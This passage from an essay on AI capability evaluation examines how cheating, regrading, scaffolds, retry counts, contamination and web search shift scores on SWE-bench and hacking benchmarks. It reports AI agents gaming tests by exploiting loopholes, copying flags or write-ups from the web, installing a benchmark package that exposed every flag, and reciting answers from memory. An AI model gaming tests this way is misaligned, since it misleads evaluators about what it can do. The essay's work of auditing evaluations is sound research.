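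An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose β is 1 and a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. Three attempts succeed honestly, three fail and four involve cheating. If we fit the curve to these attempts alone, the time horizon is about 7 hours when cheating counts as failure, 16 hours when we discard the cheating runs and 37 hours when cheating counts as success. A real analysis also includes short tasks, but if the model solves nearly all of them, they provide little information about where the curve crosses 50%.

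Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated measures something different. Counting them as successes includes the model's skill at exploiting the test, which the tasks weren't meant to measure. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, but the SWE-Bench Pro reruns with blocked answers show that models often can. Discarding them is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

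Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would be better, as with leaked answers. In the meantime, METR judged from OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and from the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones.

Whether cheating counts as success can reverse the result of a scaffold comparison. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks honestly and cheats on 2% with an old scaffold, then solves 38% honestly and cheats on 12% with a new one. The new scaffold scores 8 points higher if cheating counts as success and 2 points lower if it counts as failure. Two reports that use different rules for counting cheating can't be compared without the underlying runs.

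### Regrading old and new outputs

Old and new outputs need the same grader, and regrading is cheap for software patches if someone has kept them. The maintainers of SWE-bench publish the patches that teams submit, which is how *UTBoost* could regrade the leaderboard. Its results for SWE-bench Lite let us see what happens to the gap between two scaffolds with the same model:

| Model | Scaffolds compared | Original scores | Regraded scores | Gap before, then after (points) |
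|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | File retrieval, CodeR | 2.7%, 28.3% | 2.3%, 26.7% | 25.7, then 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent, Agentless-1.5 | 18.3%, 32.0% | 17.0%, 30.3% | 13.7, then 13.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | File retrieval, SWE-agent | 4.3%, 11.7% | 4.3%, 11.7% | 7.3, then 7.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless-1.5, OpenHands | 40.7%, 41.7% | 38.3%, 40.7% | 1.0, then 2.3 |

The three large gaps barely changed under these tests, including the GPT-4 gap that OpenAI used in 2024 as an example of how much scaffolds matter. So weak tests don't explain the large scaffold gains of that period, although the comparisons don't control for budget or benchmark tuning.

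There is a simple reason why large gaps hold up. If stronger tests reject the same share q of passing patches from both scaffolds, the gap shrinks by that same share:

regraded gain = (1 − q) × original gain

Even if the tests rejected 20% of the patches, GPT-4o's gain of 13.7 points would still be about 11. Small gaps are less reliable, because a slight difference in q between the two scaffolds can outweigh them. For example, the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled because Agentless-1.5 lost seven tasks in regrading and OpenHands lost three.

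Whether regrading is enough depends on what the repair changed. Dan and colleagues found that, in one task, the old SWE-Bench Pro grader couldn't install its hidden tests if the model had edited a particular data file, which every correct patch had to edit. The repaired grader accepts the same patch, so old patches can be graded again.

Another task asked for a tool that lists the applications on a Mac, and its tests required the ending ".app" to be removed from some names. This wasn't in the instructions, and no earlier set-up had solved the task. After the team added the missing requirement, all five systems they tested solved it. Regrading the old patches wouldn't correct for this, because the models that wrote them were never given the requirement, so the old scaffold has to be run again with the new instructions.

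Regrading terminal tasks requires more storage than regrading patches. Graders for terminal tasks check the state of the whole environment after the model finishes, so testers can regrade an old run only if they saved that environment or enough of it to rebuild it.

If the old outputs are lost, the best substitute is to rerun the old scaffold with the same version of the model. If the company has retired that version, testers may not be able to do this. But if they still have a list of which tasks the old scaffold solved, they can compare the two scaffolds on the tasks whose instructions, environment and grading have not changed. That comparison is fair for those tasks, but they may be easier or harder than the ones that needed repair.

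With only the old total, testers can calculate a range. If the old scaffold solved n of N tasks and the benchmark later dropped d of them, its score on the remaining tasks lies between

(n − d) / (N − d) and n / (N − d)

as long as n is at least d and no more than N − d. The repaired SWE-Bench Pro dropped 89 of 731 tasks. An old scaffold that had solved 366 of the original tasks, or 50%, could have scored anywhere from 43% to 57% on the 642 that remain. That range is 14 points wide even before allowing for the 391 tasks that the team repaired. If a new scaffold scored 60%, its gain from the change of scaffold could be anything from 3 to 17 points on the old grading, and the repairs could move it outside that range.

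## What lies behind the largest gains in cyber evaluations?

The best-known example of hidden capability in security tests involves most of the causes described so far. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (March 2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that the company's Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81 tasks from InterCode-CTF, the benchmark of high-school hacking exercises. In December 2024, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported 81 of 85 in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. The published score rose from 29% to 95% in nine months. Palisade concluded that previous studies "did not access the full extent of models' capabilities".

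Palisade's own experiments support much of that conclusion, but the jump from 29% to 95% does not, because the two scores come from different companies' models.

### Four scores from four set-ups

Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues published the original score in 2023 in *Language Agents as Hackers*. In September 2024, Abramovich and colleagues presented *EnIGMA*, a scaffold whose interactive tools let a model keep a program open and type into it over several turns. The dashes mark details missing from Palisade's comparison of the scores.

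| | Original authors | DeepMind | EnIGMA | Palisade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | – | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning |
| Scaffold | Simple command loop | – | Interactive tools | ReAct with a planning step |
| Attempts per task | 1 | – | – | Up to 5 |
| Turns per attempt | 10 | – | – | 30 |
| Environment | Ubuntu with Python, a compiler and a debugger | – | – | Kali Linux (made for security testing) with extra tools |
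| Tasks solved | 40 of 100 | 24 of 81 | 72 of 100 | 81 of 85 |

The task sets differ as well. Palisade dropped 15 tasks: twelve that needed unavailable internet resources, two that required a model to look at images, and one whose flag no longer matched the website it came from. These exclusions look reasonable, although Yang and colleagues had originally solved all 100 tasks by hand inside the test environment. DeepMind's total is slightly unclear, since Palisade's list of the tasks that DeepMind excluded would leave 78 tasks instead of 81.

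Forty solved tasks are 40% of 100 but 47% of 85, so changing only the total can move a score by seven percentage points. To rescore the original GPT-4 result on Palisade's task list, we need to know how many of GPT-4's 40 successes were among the 15 dropped tasks. The published results by category limit the possibilities. For example, three of the dropped tasks were in binary exploitation, where GPT-4 had solved nothing. Across all categories, it must have solved between 28 and 40 of the remaining 85 tasks, or 33% to 47%.

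The same calculation weakens Palisade's claim to have beaten EnIGMA by 95% to 72%. EnIGMA would have solved between 57 and 72 of the 85 tasks that Palisade kept, or 67% to 85%. Palisade's simpler ReAct scaffold solved 71 with one attempt per task. If EnIGMA also had one attempt per task, and all 72 of its successes were among those 85 tasks, the two scaffolds performed almost equally.

Categories with few tasks can also mislead. Palisade says it "saturated" binary exploitation, but only one of that category's original four tasks was left. Studies still use different task totals. For example, *unix-ctf* (2026) scores its models on all 100 tasks.

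### GPT-4o in the old and new scaffolds

Palisade's results include a comparison that keeps the model fixed. Its baseline scaffold, based on the original design, gave the model ten turns, showed it only the last five commands and their results, and cut each result to 500 characters. In this scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with up to ten. The extra attempts alone added 17 tasks, or 20 percentage points.

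Palisade then made several changes together. It showed the model the full history and up to 3,500 characters of each result, installed more tools, and used a GPT-4o feature called structured output, which forces replies into a fixed format. It also replaced the baseline's prompts with ReAct, in which the model writes a thought before each command. The one-attempt results for GPT-4o, followed by the final score with five attempts, were:

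| Set-up | Tasks solved (of 85) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 10 turns, one attempt | 26 | |
| ReAct and the other changes, 10 turns, one attempt | 71 | +45 |
| Planning step by o1-preview, 30 turns, one attempt | 76 | +5 |
| The same system, five attempts | 81 | +5 |

GPT-4o gained 45 tasks, or 53 percentage points, without more attempts or turns. Palisade's chart of one-attempt results makes this gain look smaller because the baseline bar shows o1-preview's score of 49 tasks.

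More attempts can't explain the 45-task gain. With one attempt of ten turns, the ReAct scaffold solved 28 more tasks than the baseline with ten such attempts. Palisade doesn't report the baseline's score with five attempts, but it should lie between the 26 tasks solved with one attempt and the 43 solved with ten. ReAct solved 76 tasks with five attempts, so its advantage with five attempts each would be roughly 33 to 50 tasks.

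This is strong evidence that the baseline missed much of what GPT-4o could do on these tasks. It is also evidence that the baseline suited GPT-4o badly. The older GPT-4 solved 40 tasks in the baseline with one attempt, 14 more than GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had matched GPT-4 in the baseline, the gain from the new scaffold would have been 31 tasks instead of 45. An evaluator whose scaffold already worked well with GPT-4o would have had less to gain from Palisade's changes.

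Palisade also developed the scaffold on the same 85 tasks it used for the final score. It read the logs, installed tools that the model had tried to use, and adjusted when the model should plan. Luck in choosing the best version can explain only a little of the gain. If scores vary between runs by as much as the rough noise estimate for coding scaffolds, the best of 50 equally good versions would look about 8 points, or 7 tasks, better than it was. But without testing the scaffold on new tasks, nobody can tell how many of the 45 came from changes that fit picoCTF particularly well.

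### Which change did the work?

Palisade calls ReAct its most significant improvement, but never tested it without the other changes. Another scaffold, Plan&Solve, had the same improvements to tools, history and output, and solved 56 tasks with one attempt. If Plan&Solve also ran on GPT-4o, which the paper doesn't state, the shared improvements and a planning step together added 30 solved tasks. ReAct solved 15 more tasks than Plan&Solve.

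The ReAct prompt doesn't always help. In earlier InterCode experiments with GPT-3.5, Yang and colleagues found that ReAct raised the success rate on database questions from 47.3% to 58.7% but lowered it on command-line tasks from 46.5% to 20.5%. The comparison is unfair to ReAct, because only the other method stopped automatically at the first right answer. Still, the result is a reason not to credit all of Palisade's gain to a prompt that asks for thoughts.

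To find out which parts of its final system mattered, Palisade changed one part at a time and ran the system again with five attempts:

| Change to the final system | Tasks solved (of 85) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | |
| GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o | 71 | 10 |
| No structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No planning | 78 | 3 |
| No added packages | 78 | 3 |
| 10-second limit on commands instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
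| Planning by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 | 2 |

A system that ran entirely on GPT-4o still solved 79 tasks, or 93%, so using a second model for planning made little difference. Losses of two to four tasks may be due to chance, since the paper reports no repeats of these runs.

Removing structured output lowered performance more than removing any other part of the scaffold. Structured output helped the model write valid commands and submit flags in the right form. A model that finds a flag but formats it wrongly has shown the skill the task is meant to test, so this part of the gain is closer to fixing a fault in the scaffold than to making the model better at hacking. The same fault may also help explain GPT-4o's poor baseline score.

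Excluding the two changes of model, the losses add up to 21 tasks. Going from five attempts to one loses another 5. The total gain from the baseline was 55 tasks, so these tests leave 29 unexplained. Palisade didn't remove the ReAct prompt or restore the old limits on history, and either could account for many of those 29.

The losses from removing one part of a scaffold also look too small when something else can replace that part. With 30 turns and five attempts, the model could have installed some missing packages itself. In an example run that Yang and colleagues published, the second command installs a forensics tool. The added packages might have mattered more in Palisade's first ReAct runs, which had only ten turns.

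Powerful tools may have done the hard part of some tasks, even though removing the packages lowered performance only slightly. Palisade installed RsaCtfTool, a program that automates attacks on weak encryption keys, and software for looking up numbers in FactorDB. Its final system solved 14 of 15 cryptography tasks, whereas GPT-4 had solved 4 of 19 in the original study. The paper doesn't report how many of the 14 depended on these tools.

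Four further experiments would separate the main causes:

- Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4 in Palisade's new scaffold, to separate the effect of the model from the rest of the published gain.
- The old prompt with the new tools, history and output format, to isolate ReAct.
- The old scaffold with five attempts, to replace the estimated range with a measurement.
- The old and new scaffolds on CTF tasks that Palisade hadn't seen, to test for benchmark tuning.

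The first matters most for the jump from 29% to 95%. GPT-4o's baseline score of 31% is close to Gemini 1.0's 29%, but the change of model may still explain part of the jump, because Gemini 1.0 might have gained much less from the new scaffold.

### Nine flags without solving

Palisade suspected that its models had seen the benchmark in training. When a scaffold running GPT-3.5 got stuck, it sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks. In another case, a model working on task 16 used the web address from task 54 and found the flag for that task.

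To test for contamination, Palisade told the model to submit flags without solving the tasks and gave it 12 turns per task. It got nine flags right. Seven of them took only one or two turns, which Palisade interprets as a sign that those tasks were easy. Two of the seven tasks are identical.

Even if all nine flags came from memory and all nine tasks are among the 81 that the final system solved, dropping them leaves 72 successes on 76 tasks, or 95%. Flags that the model can recite on request therefore can't explain the high score.

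But the check can't rule out other effects of training data. A model may remember the method from a published walkthrough without remembering the flag. Many picoCTF flags end in a string of random-looking characters, which is harder to memorise than the trick that solves the task. A model may also recall a flag only after it has seen the task's files, or only when asked in a different way, so testing with one kind of prompt can miss memorised answers, just as testing with a poor scaffold can miss skill.

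The check also doesn't cover answers that the model finds online during a run. Tasks 16 and 54 show that the model could reach at least some websites, and walkthroughs for picoCTF tasks are easy to find. The paper doesn't report a search of the logs for walkthroughs.

Palisade concludes that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, which may explain why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini. It still believes that the improvements from its scaffold are real. That is probably right for GPT-4o, since any material it had memorized was also available to it in the baseline, where it solved only 26 tasks. Contamination is a more serious problem for the comparison with Gemini 1.0, because one model may have been trained on material that the other was not.

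### Project Naptime

Palisade took its inspiration from a similar result six months earlier. According to Palisade, the scaffold design in Google's Project Naptime raised scores on one set of security tests from 5% to 100%, and on another from 24% to 76%. The original post, by Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, gives enough detail to check how much of each gain came from the design.

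The tests came from Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which generated small programs with security flaws, mostly at random so that models couldn't have memorised them. In the buffer overflow tests, the model has to write an input too long for the memory set aside for it, so that the excess overwrites a nearby number. Changing the number earns half a point, and giving it a value in the required range earns a full point. In the memory corruption tests, the model has to make the program crash.

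Meta's prompt gave the model the source code and allowed only one answer, with no written reasoning. Bhatt and colleagues concluded from the low scores that the models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their current state. Glazunov and Brand thought Meta's conditions made the tests unrealistically hard. Naptime let the model reason, browse the code, run Python scripts and inspect the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. It then checked automatically whether the attack had worked.

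Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt and tested both set-ups with 1, 10 and 20 attempts. In the memory corruption rows below, both set-ups use AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. The scores are for GPT-4 Turbo, with the best attempt counting for each test:

| Tests | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
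|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, easy crash removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, most of the gain comes from Naptime itself. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt use about as many model calls as one 16-step Naptime attempt, though the later Naptime calls probably contain more text. In this rough comparison, the score rises from 0.20 with Meta's prompt to 0.71 with Naptime. None of the 20 answers with Meta's prompt fully solved a test, and all of their points were half marks for changing the number.

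The tools alone weren't enough either. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same tools and scored only 0.04 with one attempt and 0.21 with 20, almost the same as with Meta's prompt. But part of its failure may have been due to the wording of the task, which didn't mention that the program had a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

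### A new crash detector and an easy crash

The memory corruption result is much weaker evidence that the scaffold helped. None of the models in the post had its starting score of 0.24. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, and Glazunov and Brand got the same score when they repeated the test. Adding AddressSanitizer, with the same prompt and one attempt, doubled the score to 0.32. This was a sensible repair, since some memory errors would otherwise have gone unnoticed, but it changed the grading and would have raised the score without Naptime.

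Many of the programs also had an unintended weakness that let the model crash them without corrupting any memory, by supplying a character that one function didn't expect. Glazunov and Brand found this when they reviewed the results. After they removed the faulty check and ran everything again, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

On the corrected tests, Naptime added only 6 points with one attempt. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower in Naptime (0.22) than with Meta's prompt (0.27). GPT-4 Turbo showed no gain when the number of model calls was similar, scoring 0.32 both with 20 answers using Meta's prompt and with one Naptime attempt.

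But GPT-4 Turbo gained more from extra attempts in Naptime. With Meta's prompt, its score stopped improving at 0.32 after ten attempts. In Naptime, it rose from 0.51 with ten attempts to 0.55 with 20. Naptime's design seems to have helped the model use repeated attempts, which is a real elicitation gain even though it barely shows with a single attempt.

Benchmark tuning is a smaller concern for Naptime than for Palisade. Project Zero had been developing Naptime for work on real software since mid-2023, before Meta published the tests. Glazunov and Brand also didn't search extensively for the highest-scoring settings. Willison (2024) notes that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. This shows that the approach could work outside the benchmark, though one discovery can't confirm the size of the benchmark gain.

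### How much of each gain has a known cause?

The table below breaks down the gains made without changing the model. It gives ranges because the gain credited to the scaffold or to the number of attempts depends on which change is counted first. For GPT-4o, the ranges also account for the unknown baseline score with five attempts.

| Model and tests | Total gain (points) | Scaffold and tools | Attempts | Grading |
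|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF, baseline to ReAct with five attempts | 59 | 39 to 59 | 0 to 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 98 | 69 to 80 | 18 to 29 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, memory corruption without the easy crash | 43 | 6 to 23 | 6 to 23 | 14 |

In the last row, the scaffold and the attempts each add 6 points alone and 29 together, so 17 points depend on having both. GPT-4o's further rise from 76 to 81 tasks on InterCode-CTF came from the planning step and the longer runs, but Palisade's tests can't reliably separate how much each contributed to those five tasks.

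The "scaffold and tools" column gives an upper limit on elicitation in the strict sense. For InterCode-CTF, it includes an unknown amount of benchmark tuning, help from programs that carry out attacks, and possibly remembered or retrieved solutions. For Naptime, it combines the effects of reasoning, tools and feedback, because Glazunov and Brand didn't test them separately.

The published rise from 29% to 95% can't be divided between model and scaffold, because nobody ran Gemini 1.0 in Palisade's scaffold or GPT-4o in DeepMind's. The same goes for EnIGMA's 72%. An evaluator estimating how much capability a poor scaffold can hide should start from GPT-4o's 53-point gain with one attempt, and treat it as the result of replacing a scaffold that suited the model unusually badly.

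## How many captured flags show hacking skill?

Part of GPT-4o's gain on InterCode-CTF could still come from flags that the model got without hacking anything, since any matching string earns the point. Instead of exploiting the weakness planted in the task, the model may have read the flag in an exposed file, remembered it from training, guessed it, or copied it from a write-up, a solution that players often post after a contest ends.

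### Old tasks and live contests

Live contests are a good source of fresh tasks because write-ups don't exist while a contest is still running. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, in five online contests in July and August 2025. In D-CIPHER, one copy of the model plans and hands out jobs to others. The paper also tested the same combinations on 180 NYU CTF Bench tasks from contests held between 2017 and 2023. Each combination had three attempts per task, at up to about $3 per attempt. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old tasks and 6.3% in the live contests.

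Memorised solutions could explain the difference, since the training data of all three models extends past 2023. But the live tasks may also have been harder. To check, Lee and colleagues compared the weights that CTFtime, a site that tracks contests, gives each event based on participation, results and votes. The average weight was 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the old ones. Lee and colleagues call these broadly comparable, but the live contests were harder on this measure, and a weight for a whole contest is a crude guide to its individual tasks. Each model did 2.2 to 2.4 times as well on the old tasks as on the live ones. Harder live tasks could produce ratios this similar, and so could write-ups that every company had collected for training. Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two explanations.

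EnIGMA outscored D-CIPHER on both the old tasks and the live contests. It solved 16.3% of the old tasks to D-CIPHER's 12.6%, and 7.2% of the live ones to D-CIPHER's 5.3%. The gap shrank from 3.7 points to 1.9, but EnIGMA's score was 1.3 to 1.4 times D-CIPHER's in both cases. Old solutions may therefore have raised both scaffolds' scores on the old tasks without creating EnIGMA's lead. The evidence is thin, because most of the live lead comes from GPT-4.1, which solved 17 of about 176 tasks with EnIGMA and nine with D-CIPHER. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nine with each.

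A system can rank respectably even if it solves few challenges. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), recent systems solve enough challenges that they would place in the upper half of a live leaderboard. In SekaiCTF, one of the paper's five contests, GPT-4.1 in EnIGMA came 651st of 2,239 teams, partly because more than half of the teams solved nothing.

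Results also vary with the contest. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an autonomous system that won a four-hour student contest at Florida State University in November 2025, with 215 points to the best human team's 205. Most of the students had taken the university's course on offensive security. The win is good evidence that a general-purpose model with off-the-shelf tools can solve new tasks, but one small contest can't show how the system would do in harder contests.

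Anthropic has entered Claude in cyber competitions to evaluate it. To measure a scaffold's gain this way, testers would have to run the old and new scaffolds in the same contest, because the tasks are no longer new once people publish write-ups. Lee and colleagues built software that makes this practical. The scaffolds share one team account, but each has access only to its own progress, and only the first correct flag for each task goes to the contest.

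### A search tool that nearly doubled the score

Lee and colleagues then gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and prompted it to begin with a search. Its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 solves to 130 across the three models.

At first, this looks like elicitation, because the model's weights, the tasks, the grader, the number of attempts and the cost limit all stayed the same. Human players also search the web when they start a challenge, so the tool seems fair to provide. An evaluator could probably repeat the gain with another model or on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, because those tasks have write-ups too.

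But the logs contain 71 attempts to use published answers. In 63 of them, the model copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a write-up. In one run, the model installed the benchmark's own software package, which gave it access to every flag. The prompt may have encouraged this, since one version's example plan called for research into "techniques and solutions".

Published answers could account for the whole gain. If each of the 71 attempts had produced a separate solve, removing those solves would leave 59 of the 130, fewer than D-CIPHER achieved with no search tool. Subtracting all 71 would overcorrect, though, because the model might have solved some of those tasks anyway, as happened when testers blocked lookups in software tasks.

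A search tool can also help a model without giving it the solution. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which the model read general guides to attack techniques and then exploited the program. But D-CIPHER solved the same task without searching, so the example doesn't show that the guides raised the score.

Researchers still need to enter both versions of D-CIPHER in a live contest, where a search can find techniques but not write-ups. Lee and colleagues entered only the original. If the version with search did better there too, the part of the gain that persisted would count as elicitation.

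### Telling a model not to use what it remembers

To estimate how much memorised solutions had helped, Lee and colleagues added an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompt telling GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment" and to rely on their own reasoning. Solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers conclude that a significant portion of the original successes probably came from contamination.

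The drop is weak evidence for this. Everything a model knows about hacking is pre-trained knowledge, so a model that took the instruction broadly would avoid standard methods as well as remembered answers. A model also can't reliably tell where an idea came from, so it may keep using memorised solutions, which would make the drop too small. Chance could also explain the drop. If all the results were independent, the difference of 14 solves would have a standard error of about 9, though the real error is smaller because both conditions used the same tasks.

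Testing the same prompt in a live contest would show how much the instruction itself lowers performance. No write-ups of those tasks exist for the model to remember, so a similar drop would suggest that the instruction suppresses legitimate knowledge.

Another approach is to change the task, which works even if the model ignores instructions. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) rewrote 16 Python tasks from InterCode-CTF and Cybench so that the code looked different but had the same weakness. Renaming the variables and functions, or adding one kind of useless code, made little difference to the 13 model set-ups they tested. Success fell to 64% when they combined four kinds, and to 28% when they used a program that encrypts the text in the code and compresses the result. Those versions take more work to understand, so the lower scores aren't evidence of memorisation.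 The models didn't depend on familiar names, but a remembered method would still work on a renamed program.

*Reveree* (2026) tested recall directly on 88 reverse-engineering tasks, which involve working out what a program does without its source code. The researchers gave models only each task's description and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced two of the 27 picoCTF flags exactly (7.4%). No model produced any of the 61 NYU CTF Bench flags exactly.

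The researchers also renamed or reworded tasks that each model had already solved. On the NYU tasks, success fell from 100% to between 70% and 92%, depending on the model and the change. This drop exaggerates the effect of the new wording, because each model had solved the original tasks in a single run and would probably have failed some of them on a second run even without changes. The picoCTF scores fell by at most 5 points, even though the models remembered more of those flags. Ordinary variation on harder tasks explains this pattern better than memorisation does.

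### Rebuilding a run from its trace

Comparing total scores can't show how a model got any particular flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents CTF-ABACUS, a method that reconstructs each run from its transcript.

The method first merges the actions of D-CIPHER's planner and its helpers into one timeline. A judge model labels each step with its attack phase, such as gathering information or analysing weaknesses, and the technique used. Fixed rules then determine whether the flag first appeared in the target's output, in outside material or only in the model's reasoning. The judge also looks for the first step that genuinely exploited the target. A run counts as a genuine solve if the flag came from the target after that step.

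Milner and colleagues applied this to 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 tasks from InterCode-CTF, Cybench and two other collections. They excluded 47 runs that they couldn't evaluate. In the other 1,388, the models recovered 1,056 flags:

| How the model got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the target, after an observed exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
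| From the target, with no observed exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| Derived in its reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked in the run's context, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Across the four benchmarks, 62% to 87% of captured flags had an observed exploit. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score, by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The paper gives these reductions as percentages, but its totals show that they are points. Over all runs, the success rate fell from 76% to 55%, a drop of about 21 points, or 27% in relative terms.

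The size of the correction depends heavily on which flags we count. The success rate is 64% if we also accept derived flags, and 75%, barely below the original score, if we exclude only the flags that models recalled or looked up.

### Flags without an observed exploit

A model can capture a flag without running an exploit or having memorised the answer. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, human reviewers judged that the model had recalled nine and derived 115, meaning that it worked them out without running a command that displayed them. All six models derived the flag on one reverse-engineering task. A human player who worked out the flag on paper would rightly get full credit.

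The 151 flags that came from the target without an observed exploit are harder to interpret. Some tasks are so simple that there is hardly anything to exploit. In one InterCode-CTF task that Honarvar and colleagues used, the intended solution is to run a Python file that comes with the task. A model that does this solves the task legitimately but shows almost no hacking skill. In other tasks, the environment exposes a flag that the model should have had to work for.

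Testers can't fix this just by removing a few bad tasks. In 196 tasks, at least one model recovered the flag, and in 40% of those, some recoveries followed an observed exploit and others didn't. Only five tasks exposed the flag to all six models.

Milner and colleagues describe two shortcuts in detail. In both cases, a broken connection had kept the model from doing the task properly. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and gave the flag. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach a Cybench server and found the organisers' write-up online instead. Counting these runs as successes overstates the models' skill, but counting them as failures would penalise the models for a fault in the test. The remedy is to repair the connection and rerun the tasks.

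The method's verdicts are fairly reliable. Security researchers judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing them, and agreed with 93.5% of its genuine-solve verdicts and 86.7% of its verdicts that a flag came from the target but no exploit was observed. If those rates held for all the runs, about 50 of the genuine-solve verdicts would be wrong, and about 20 of the flags without an observed exploit would be genuine solves. The share backed by an exploit would then be about 70% instead of 73%.

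Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler check, which searched for keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It marked as suspicious 28% of the flags backed by an exploit and 29% of those with neither an exploit nor a derivation, so it was useless for telling them apart. The same command can be part of honest analysis in one run and reveal an exposed flag in another. CAISI warns that reading only a few transcripts may also miss rare behaviour such as cheating.

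### Lookups and recent scores on Cybench

The 0.3% rate of successful cheating that Hamin and Edelman reported for Cybench comes from very few runs. CAISI found three runs of GPT-5 and one of o3 that solved a task with a flag or walkthrough from the internet. It found no such runs by the other models it reviewed. All 14 models tried to guess a flag on at least one task, but no guess succeeded. Models also found one flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

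For this review, several models read each transcript alongside information about the intended solution, and each rated, from 1 to 10, its confidence that cheating had occurred. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5.

In Milner and colleagues' 1,388 runs, models looked up only eight flags, although they could reach at least part of the web. Lee and colleagues recorded 71 attempts after adding a search tool to the same scaffold and telling the model to use it first. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models and most of the tasks were different, but it suggests that the rate depends a good deal on whether the scaffold directs the model to search, and that evaluators can't apply CAISI's 0.3% to other set-ups.

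Some newer models have reached the top score on Cybench. Published notes on an Anthropic system card give single-attempt results for 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89%, Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%, and both Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved 100%. AI World describes the Opus 4.6 result as pass@30, which would be a much weaker result. The notes list 30 trials per task for that model, so AI World may have confused the number of trials with the number of attempts allowed.

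In Milner and colleagues' experiment, the median model recovered the flag on only 36% of Cybench tasks. Some of those models are weaker than Anthropic's, and the $3 limit per attempt may have stopped some runs early. The failed connection to a Cybench server suggests that faults in the environment also lowered the score. Even this score includes flags that the models didn't earn, since 31% of the flags recovered on Cybench had neither an observed exploit nor a derivation behind them.

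### Auditing a gain instead of a score

Milner and colleagues tested only D-CIPHER, so their results can't show how much of a gain from a better scaffold would survive an audit. To find out, testers would have to audit the old and new runs in the same way. If the old and new scaffolds recover flags on shares r₁ and r₂ of the tasks, and shares g₁ and g₂ of those flags have an observed exploit behind them, then

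audited gain = g₂ × r₂ − g₁ × r₁

Suppose a new scaffold raises the share of recovered flags from 40% to 60%, a raw gain of 20 points:

| Flags backed by an exploit, old scaffold | Flags backed by an exploit, new scaffold | Audited gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 14.6 |
| 73% | 50% | 0.8 |
| 62% | 87% | 27.4 |

In the second row, the new scaffold might include a search tool that finds published flags, so almost none of the gain remains after the audit. In the third, it might repair a connection so that models can attack the target instead of looking for the answer elsewhere. The audited gain is then larger than the raw gain, because many of the old scaffold's successes didn't come from hacking.

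In Milner and colleagues' data, the audit's effect differed far more between benchmarks than between models. If the same were true of scaffolds, the first row would be the usual case, and testers could correct old gains with a single factor for each benchmark. But a scaffold can change how a model gets its flags, as Lee and colleagues' search tool shows, so testers need the traces from both scaffolds.

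## Can past gains still estimate what an evaluation missed?

Testers can correct a past gain because someone has already built the better scaffold and run it. An evaluator with a new model has one score and nothing better to compare it with. The case for using past gains anyway is a base-rate argument, which predicts a new case from what usually happened in earlier ones:

1. Collect cases in which later work raised a fixed model's score.
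2. Take the typical gain.
3. Assume that the new evaluation missed about as much as the earlier ones did.
4. Add the typical gain to the new score as a safety margin, and compare the total with the level considered dangerous.

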